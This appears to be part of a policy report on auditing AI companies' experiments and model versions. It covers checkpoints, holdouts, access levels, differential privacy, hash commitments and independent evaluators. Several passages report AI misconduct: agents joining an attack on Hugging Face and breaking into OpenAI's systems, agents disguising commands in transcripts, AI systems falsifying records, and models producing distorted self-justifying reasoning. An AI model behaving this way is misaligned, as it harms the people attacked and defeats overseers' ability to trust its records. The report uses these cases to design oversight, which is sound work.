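An external auditor would need more than the model's own account of its behavior. When Williams and colleagues gave their trained models a private space to reason in, the models often produced distorted reasoning that justified whatever training had rewarded.

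The same training procedure can also produce models that behave differently, so an auditor needs the models themselves.

### Stored checkpoints and system prompts

An auditor can find out what a past version of a model did only by running it, and past versions disappear quickly. In September 2025, *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) had four language models decide whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. A year later, companies had retired two of the models, and a third was no longer available through the service Facchini had used. The fourth still had the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities was only about four-fifths as large. New York City accepts a bias audit of hiring software for up to a year, during which the audited model could change or disappear in the same way.

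*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models through APIs. None published enough for an outsider to verify that the model it was serving was the one in its safety reports. All nine gave their models dated or numbered names, but only two published a central list showing which version each general name currently pointed to.

Storage is probably a smaller obstacle than preserving everything around the model. If Cursor had released the maximum of 576 versions in four months, and each took up one terabyte, keeping them all would cost about $11,500 a month at an illustrative price of $20 per terabyte. But the company would also have to save the system prompt, filters and routing rules with each checkpoint, and a chatbot that searches the web would still find different pages a year later.

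### The power to run new tests

Even complete records cover only what the company thought to test. An auditor could fill some of the gaps by assigning a test account to each variant, including rare ones that an outside panel might miss. The auditor could then send every account the same prompts many times and attribute any consistent difference to the variant. This would apply the paired-ads method to chatbots, although the accounts would need realistic histories to reveal the effects of personalization.

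An auditor can use test accounts to see how a chatbot behaves, but would need the power to request an experiment on users to see how it affects people. Stray and colleagues reranked social media feeds without the platforms' help, but only on desktop computers. Only a platform could test the prediction in their paper, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, that the effects would be larger if a platform made the change itself, partly because creators would then have a reason to post differently.

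An experiment requested by an auditor should not expose more people to a suspected harm. If an auditor thinks a chatbot's follow-up questions encourage dependence, the company can remove the questions for a random group of the users who already receive them.

### A sample entry and five checks

The following register entry describes an invented chatbot test.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test and dates | T-2041; registered March 2; ran March 9–22 |
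| Idea | Ending replies with a question will bring more people back |
| Variants | A: current system prompt. B: same prompt, plus an instruction to end each reply with a question |
| Model | Checkpoint 17 for both |
| Assignment | 100,000 adults per variant, at random |
| Launch metric | Share of users active in the second week |
| Result | A: 60.0% of 100,000 users. B: 60.6% of 98,500 users |
| Harm measure | Assigned users with a conversation flagged for emotional reliance: 150 in A, 180 in B; not significant |
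| Related tests | None |
| Decision | Released B to everyone on March 30; head of product approved |

The gain in active users has a z-score of about 2.7, well above the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the decision looks sound. An auditor could check the decision in five ways.

1. **Is the register complete?** The auditor searches the assignment software and finds three earlier tests of similar prompts, none of them in the register. If none of the four prompts had any effect, the chance that at least one would show a significant gain would be about 10%, compared with 2.5% for a single test.

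2. **Did the company compare the groups it had assigned?** The exposure log lists 100,000 users for each variant, but the result for B covers only 98,500. The other 1,500 had turned the questions off, and the company dropped them from the analysis. Only 30% of them were active in the second week. With these users restored, B's rate falls to 60.1% and z to about 0.6, so there is no longer good evidence of a gain.

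3. **Did the company choose the metric in advance?** The register's edit history shows that staff entered the launch metric on March 2, a week before the test began. The entry passes this check.

4. **Who experienced the harm?** The auditor looks at the 5% of users who were most active before the test. Among these, the number with flagged conversations rises from 40 of 5,000 with A to 70 of 5,000 with B, which gives z ≈ 2.9. Among everyone else, the number is 110 in both groups. This is fairly strong evidence if the auditor had planned to examine heavy users. If the auditor had searched 20 subgroups for a difference, it would not survive a standard correction.

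5. **Did users receive the version that the company tested?** The auditor rebuilds B from the stored checkpoint and prompt, then compares its replies with the live product's. They match. But both versions often ask another question after the user has said goodbye, which suggests a possible cause of the flagged conversations.

The auditor still wouldn't have proved that the questions harmed anyone. The auditor would next request an experiment that removes the questions for a random half of the heaviest users.

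### Year-long holdouts

A two-week test like this one can't show what a year of changes adds up to. To measure that, a company needs a holdout. It randomly picks, say, 1% of its users in January and keeps them on the current version while everyone else receives the updates. In December, it compares the two groups. Suppose the company released 50 changes, each of which raised weekly return by 0.1 points in its own test. Together, they should have raised it by 5 points. If the holdout shows a gain of only 2, some of the effects probably faded, overlapped or were luck.

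The Knight-Georgetown Institute proposes that platforms continuously run holdouts of at least 12 months, publish the aggregate results, and have an independent third party audit them. The auditor could check that the company chose the holdout group at random, withheld updates from it, and accounted for people who left. Lubin and colleagues also propose holdouts, typically of six or twelve months. Several people worked on both proposals, so the two are not independent support for holdouts.

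Short tests usually lead to the same decision as longer ones. Sigerson and colleagues cite a review of 200 tests at Netflix in which the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But they also describe a Facebook holdout that removed some quality rules from users' feeds, including one against clickbait. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. A company that looked only at the first month might have dropped the rules for everyone, and even a 12-month holdout might have missed the reversal.

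*SQR* (2018), a guide to online experiments, warns that most long-term holdouts end "without any learning" and recommends them only when the team has a clear question. An audit could provide such a question, for example whether a year of updates has increased late-night use among teenagers.

#### Why holdouts are harder for AI assistants

The main problem is that users in the holdout may be stuck with an older, less safe model. A year's delay would be hard to justify for an update like the one in October 2025, which greatly improved GPT-5's replies on OpenAI's mental-health tests.

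Lubin and colleagues would exempt changes from the holdout if withholding them would be unethical. That is sensible, but the holdout would no longer measure the total effect of the year's changes. A company could also call a change a safety fix to keep its effects out of the comparison, so the auditor would need a list of exemptions with the reason for each.

AI models also improve so quickly that people with a year-old version may switch to a competitor. Those who remain would no longer be comparable with the main group. The company would have to keep running the old model, and a product such as Composer has no stable old version unless the company freezes one.

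A possible compromise is to give everyone the current model and safety fixes, but withhold from some users the features that mainly increase use, such as reminders or follow-up questions. This would measure the effect of only some of the year's changes, but they are the ones most likely to have improved the company's metrics at users' expense.

### How much access is enough?

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. A chatbot can receive far more inputs than anyone could try, so an auditor may never find the ones that cause rare failures. The auditor also can't separate the model's behavior from the effects of the filters around it, and a company that knows the test questions can fix those answers without fixing the underlying problem.

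White-box access helps with some of this. Casper and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor with black-box access can only collect replies and look for flattery, while one with access to the model's internals can test whether the model represents the user's politics at all. If it doesn't, that is stronger evidence against this kind of flattery than a set of good replies. Outside-the-box access also helps, because an auditor who has read the company's internal evaluations can concentrate on what they missed.

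Brundage and colleagues turned the question of access into four "AI Assurance Levels" in January 2026. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | Estimated cost | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems |
| 2 | Months | $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
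| 3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| 4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways to evade checks |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They considered the fourth infeasible when they wrote. An audit of private optimization would probably require at least the second level, at which auditors read records of company decisions, interview staff from several departments, and verify that the model they test is the one users receive.

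### The case for testing from outside

Some of the most useful audits needed no inside access. The price of the cheapest audit in the table would cover the ads for 60 studies like the 2021 one of job ads on Facebook and LinkedIn, but not the researchers' time.

Outside tests are also more independent. The auditor chooses the questions and collects the evidence, so the company can't supply a misleading record, as it could have with Guidehouse. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* adds that a black-box test can work on many companies' systems and still work after a company redesigns its model. Such a test also examines the finished product directly, whereas training data or a reward definition gives only indirect evidence of how the product behaves. If a chatbot is encouraging people to stop taking their medication, a regulator may not need to know which metric led to it.

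This argument can also serve companies' interests. Casper and colleagues note that Google claimed, while lobbying on the EU AI Act in 2021, that there would "always be better methods" than access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Companies can also impede outside testing through their terms of service. Abraham and Bucknall found that the terms at six of the nine companies they studied restricted benchmarking or could discourage outside evaluation.

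Outside tests can also be expensive. In *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update*, Stray's team calls its feed experiment expensive and says recruitment and software problems delayed it by two months. The team thought better planning and reusing participants might halve the cost per person.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* concedes that black-box tests can't reveal developers' intentions or whether they followed good practices. A regulator with a small budget could still reasonably start with these tests and use the results to decide which records to demand.

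## How auditors could be given access

A company has some good reasons to refuse an auditor access to its experiment records. The records may contain private conversations or reveal secrets to competitors or hackers. Safeguards can deal with much of this, but the company may still leave out or alter records, and the auditor may depend on the company for work or access.

### Users' privacy

One safeguard is a secure room, which can be an office or a locked-down computer system. The auditor studies the data there and can take away only results that someone has checked for personal details. This suits chatbot conversations, which are hard to make anonymous because people mention their jobs, families and illnesses. But the auditor still reads the conversations, and if the company runs the room, its staff can see what the auditor is looking for.

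Alternatively, the auditor can send a query for the company to run on its own computers. The auditor might ask how many users of each variant had a conversation flagged for emotional reliance, and receive only the two totals.

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2022), in *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too*, propose an audit of this kind for social media. It tests the software that predicts how likely each user is to engage with a post or ad:

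1. The auditor uploads an ad, such as one for an engineering job, and lists of users whose gender or race the auditor knows. These users can be volunteers.
2. The platform calculates a relevance score for each user, holding temporary factors such as the time of day constant.
3. The platform counts how many people in each group received each score, adds random noise to the counts, and returns them.
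4. The auditor compares the groups.

The auditor never sees the platform's code or anyone's individual score. The scores also don't depend on rival advertisers, which makes the cause of a skew easier to identify than in a paired-ads test.

The noise provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a result can reveal about one person. With a privacy setting of ε, adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. If ε is 0.1, that factor is about 1.11, so the result reveals very little about any individual.

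#### How noise can hide a harm

In the invented chatbot test from the previous section, the number of heavy users with flagged conversations rose from 40 of 5,000 to 70 of 5,000. The gap of 30 had a standard error of about 10.4, which gave z ≈ 2.9. Suppose the company adds noise to both counts with ε = 0.1. The usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, with a standard deviation of √2 / 0.1 ≈ 14.1 for each count and 20 for the gap. The total standard error becomes

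√(10.4² + 20²) ≈ 22.5,

so z falls to about 1.3, and the auditor no longer has good evidence of harm.

The noise stays the same size however many users the test includes. With ten times as many heavy users, z would be about 7.8 even with the noise, but the company may not have that many in the test. The auditor could instead ask for less noise when studying rare, serious harms. With ε = 1, z would be about 2.8.

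Imana and colleagues calculate how many people an audit of job ads would need in each group:

n ≥ (8 / α²) × ln(3 × groups × scores / δ),

where α is the largest acceptable gap and δ is the accepted chance of error. With two groups, 100 possible scores, a 20-point gap and a 5% chance of error, the auditor needs 1,879 qualified people per group, compared with 450 without noise. For a 5-point gap, the formula gives about 30,000.

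The measure behind this formula can miss a large skew because it compares the share of each group that receives each exact score. Suppose women's scores are spread evenly from 1 to 80 and men's from 21 to 100. Men score 20 points higher on average, but the gap at any single score is at most 1.25 percentage points, so the platform would pass. The paper also describes comparing the share of each group above each score, which would show a gap of 25 percentage points.

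An auditor who could repeat a question without limit could average the noise away, so the platform has to cap the total ε. A cap of 1 would cover ten questions at 0.1 each. The paper does not specify how to divide this allowance or when to renew it.

In their 2021 study of job ads, Imana and colleagues recommended differential privacy over improvised protections such as LinkedIn's hiding of counties with very few views. An auditor who knows how much noise the platform added for differential privacy can allow for it, but can't recover a hidden count.

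*Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (2020) proposes an auditing procedure that needs no access to users or their personal data. The auditor compares how the platform's algorithm treats pairs of inputs that differ in a chosen respect. This avoids most of the privacy problem, but it would not show how many people a fault had harmed.

### Trade secrets and security

*Outsider Oversight* compares 13 audit systems, for subjects from nursing homes to organic food, and finds that all of them give auditors some access to confidential information. Secrecy is therefore a better reason to control access than to refuse it. For example, the US standards agency NIST tests face-recognition models through a special interface, so companies don't have to hand over the models.

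A company could offer access in tiers. The public might see summaries, approved researchers might see test results, and a few auditors might see reward definitions and models. But people in a lower tier may not know which records to request from a higher one.

Auditors also need a protected right to publish their findings. The company could remove trade secrets and security details from a report, but it should not be able to block the conclusions. Otherwise, an auditor who finds a serious problem may be able to tell only the company.

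#### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. The update says evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

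Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices and use company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

Two METR reviews show how much the terms of access can vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it made no redactions.

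For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied much more non-public data. Anthropic could redact that data, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. These terms allowed METR to disagree publicly with the company. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

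Both reviews concern severe risks, not product experiments. An embedded evaluator could follow an A/B test from proposal to launch, but only if the agreement covered such tests. Evaluators may also become more lenient as they get to know a company. *Outsider Oversight* cites an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, which found that monitors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before. Frequently replacing evaluators would reduce this risk, but newcomers need time to learn a company's systems, and studies of mandatory rotation have had mixed results.

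#### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate at its offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what they could and could not see.

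The first visit lasted two days. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, partly to fill gaps they had found in the data, for a total of six days. The number of agent transcripts they could examine grew from about 285 to about 1,300. They also questioned nine researchers. They took no payment, although OpenAI gave them free use of its models, which they valued at about $400,000.

OpenAI also restricted the investigation. It chose the dates the investigators could cover, which excluded the agents' later break-in to its own systems. The investigators had to request data instead of retrieving it themselves, and they couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30.

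The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents to analyze them. These agents ran on one of the models involved in the attack, and they made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. An auditor with millions of chatbot conversations to read would have similar problems.

The investigators acknowledge worrying that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They say this worry affected some judgment calls in drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions. A law requiring companies to admit investigators after serious incidents would reduce this pressure.

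### Selective or altered records

Platform-supported audits assume that the platform answers truthfully. Imana and colleagues argue that legal penalties make this reasonable, and cite Volkswagen's emissions scandal as an example. But Volkswagen cheated for years with cars that ran cleaner during official tests, and outside researchers helped expose it by measuring emissions on the road.

A hash commitment can reveal whether a company has changed a record. For the invented chatbot test, it would work like this:

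1. On March 2, a week before the test, the company writes the register entry, including the variants and the launch metric, and adds a long random number.
2. It runs the file through a hash function, which turns any file into a short code. Changing one letter produces a completely different code, and with a secure function, nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same code.
3. It sends the code to a regulator, who records the date. The random number prevents anyone from guessing likely entries and checking their codes.
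4. After the test, the company does the same for the results and the exposure log.
5. The auditor later receives the files, recalculates the codes and compares them with the regulator's.

If the company had changed the launch metric after seeing the results, the codes would not match. But it could have registered 20 entries for the same test, each with a different metric, and shown the auditor only the one that succeeded. To prevent this, the regulator should number the codes and let the auditor see the file behind any of them. The auditor would still miss tests that the company never registered. To prevent those, the company could program its assignment software to start a test only after receiving a registered code, and the auditor could inspect that software.

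A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a claim about a committed file without revealing the file. For example, the company could prove that the exposure log lists 100,000 users for each variant without identifying any of them. Proofs about simple counts are fairly practical, but proofs about a large AI model's calculations require much more computing power.

A commitment shows that a record has not changed since a certain date, and a proof shows that a claim about the record is correct. Neither shows that the record was true or complete, or that the metric was sound. In the invented test, the company dropped 1,500 users from variant B's results. A proof based on the remaining 98,500 would be mathematically valid but misleading.

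AI systems can also falsify records without the company's knowledge, and a hash made afterward would not show that the record is false. Based on small experiments, Wijk and colleagues estimate that agents disguised commands as other commands in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

#### Checks the company can't prepare for

Auditors can test whether records are missing by checking them against a second source. Wijk and colleagues randomly selected 100 messages that agents had posted and searched the transcripts for the actions that produced them. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

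An auditor of a chatbot could make a similar comparison with data from volunteers. Suppose the app displays a code for the user's current version, and 500 volunteers save theirs. If the company's exposure log is wrong for a random 1% of users, the auditor has about a 99% chance of finding at least one mismatch. The volunteers' names would have to be kept secret from the company, which could otherwise correct only their records.

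Tax collection offers some support for this method. *Outsider Oversight* notes that people are far more likely to comply with tax law when their banks and employers also report their income. Imana and colleagues suggest adding test ads to the official reviews of Meta's housing ads, so that some of the evidence would not come from Meta.

Unannounced checks make it harder for a company to prepare a good impression. Meta did this when it cleaned up common searches in its Ad Library. *Outsider Oversight* cites a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients rated the hospitals cleaner during inspection periods. An auditor could ask for the assignment records from a random day and collect them within hours. Announced visits are still useful for interviews and understanding how a company makes decisions.

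### Auditors' dependence on companies

Companies should not choose and pay their own auditors if there is a practical alternative. *Outsider Oversight* describes a two-year randomized trial in which environmental auditors were more accurate when they were paid from a common fund rather than by the firms they audited. Car owners who can choose their emissions inspectors tend to pick lenient ones, and testing stations lose customers when they fail cars.

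AI companies could pay into a similar fund, and a public board could assign the auditors. The board would need protection from political and industry pressure. Separate funding also wouldn't guarantee access. METR took no payment from OpenAI but still needs good relations with AI companies for access.

The board could also accredit auditors, discipline them, and ban them from selling other services to the companies they audit. *Outsider Oversight* recommends considering such a board, modeled on the one that has overseen US financial auditors since the Enron scandal. Enron's auditor had also sold consulting services to the company. Training matters too, because in one study food-safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the rules. But very detailed rules can encourage auditors to tick boxes instead of using their judgment.

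Accredited auditors could lose their credentials for selling secrets or mishandling users' data. Making them legally liable for careless work would encourage them to be thorough, but unlimited liability for every harm they missed might leave only the largest accounting firms willing to do the job.

Independent researchers need a different kind of protection because they work without the company's consent. Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action, and the facial-recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups that had scrutinized it. In the United States, researchers who collect data automatically have also had to worry about anti-hacking law. A legal safe harbor could protect independent researchers from lawsuits and account closures if they followed privacy and security rules.

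Under the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a US bill introduced in December 2022, the National Science Foundation would have approved researchers and projects for access to platforms' data. *Outsider Oversight* argues that access should extend beyond academics to groups such as journalists, law firms and public-interest organizations. Broader access would bring in people with different questions, but the Cambridge Analytica affair shows why all auditors, including academics, would need strict rules on data.

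### Objections to audits

Requiring auditors to approve every test in advance could slow useful changes. A company that runs 20,000 experiments a year starts about 55 a day, and some of them fix urgent problems. The company could instead register tests automatically and let auditors examine a sample later. Compliance would still cost money. Public companies in the United States spent an average of $2.2 million each to comply with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's financial reporting rules, according to a study cited in *Outsider Oversight*, so small AI companies might need an exemption.

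**Audits could discourage testing.** A company might release a change without testing it, or stop measuring harm, to avoid creating evidence against itself. To reduce this incentive, the register could include every major change, tested or not, and the rules could require companies to take a few basic measurements of harm. US regulators keep certain faults in accounting firms' work confidential if the firms fix them within 12 months. A similar rule could encourage AI companies to look for problems, but it should not cover serious harm that users need to know about.

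**Auditors certify what they can't check.** Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI is premature, because researchers have no settled way to measure it. Auditors of private optimization can answer some narrower questions, such as whether a company changed its launch metric after a test began. They should report those answers and list what they did not examine, instead of declaring a product safe. Companies may exaggerate the results anyway. For example, Clearview AI claimed 100% accuracy under a civil liberties group's test method, but that method did not address whether the company had collected people's photos legally.

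### Three ways to organize access

A public register would let anyone look for patterns, but the company would have to remove secrets and personal details from each entry. If that took an hour per experiment, 20,000 experiments would require about 11 full-time employees. A confidential register could use automatic entries, and at ten minutes each, 20,000 experiments would require about two. These times are illustrative.

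| Approach | Burden on the company | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public register | High for each entry, with some risk to trade secrets | Companies may write vague descriptions |
| Confidential register | Lower for each entry, plus secure storage and sample audits | The public must trust the auditor |
| Continuous inspection | Highest, with staff time, secure access and possibly millions of dollars a year | Inspectors may become too close to the company |

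In a progress report, METR (2026) argues that periodically assessing a whole company is much more promising for misalignment risks than assessing one model at its release. A confidential register would probably be the best starting point for auditing product experiments. The regulator could publish the number of registered tests, and release summaries of them later, when they would be less useful to competitors. It could reserve continuous inspection for the companies with the most users and for those whose records had failed a check.
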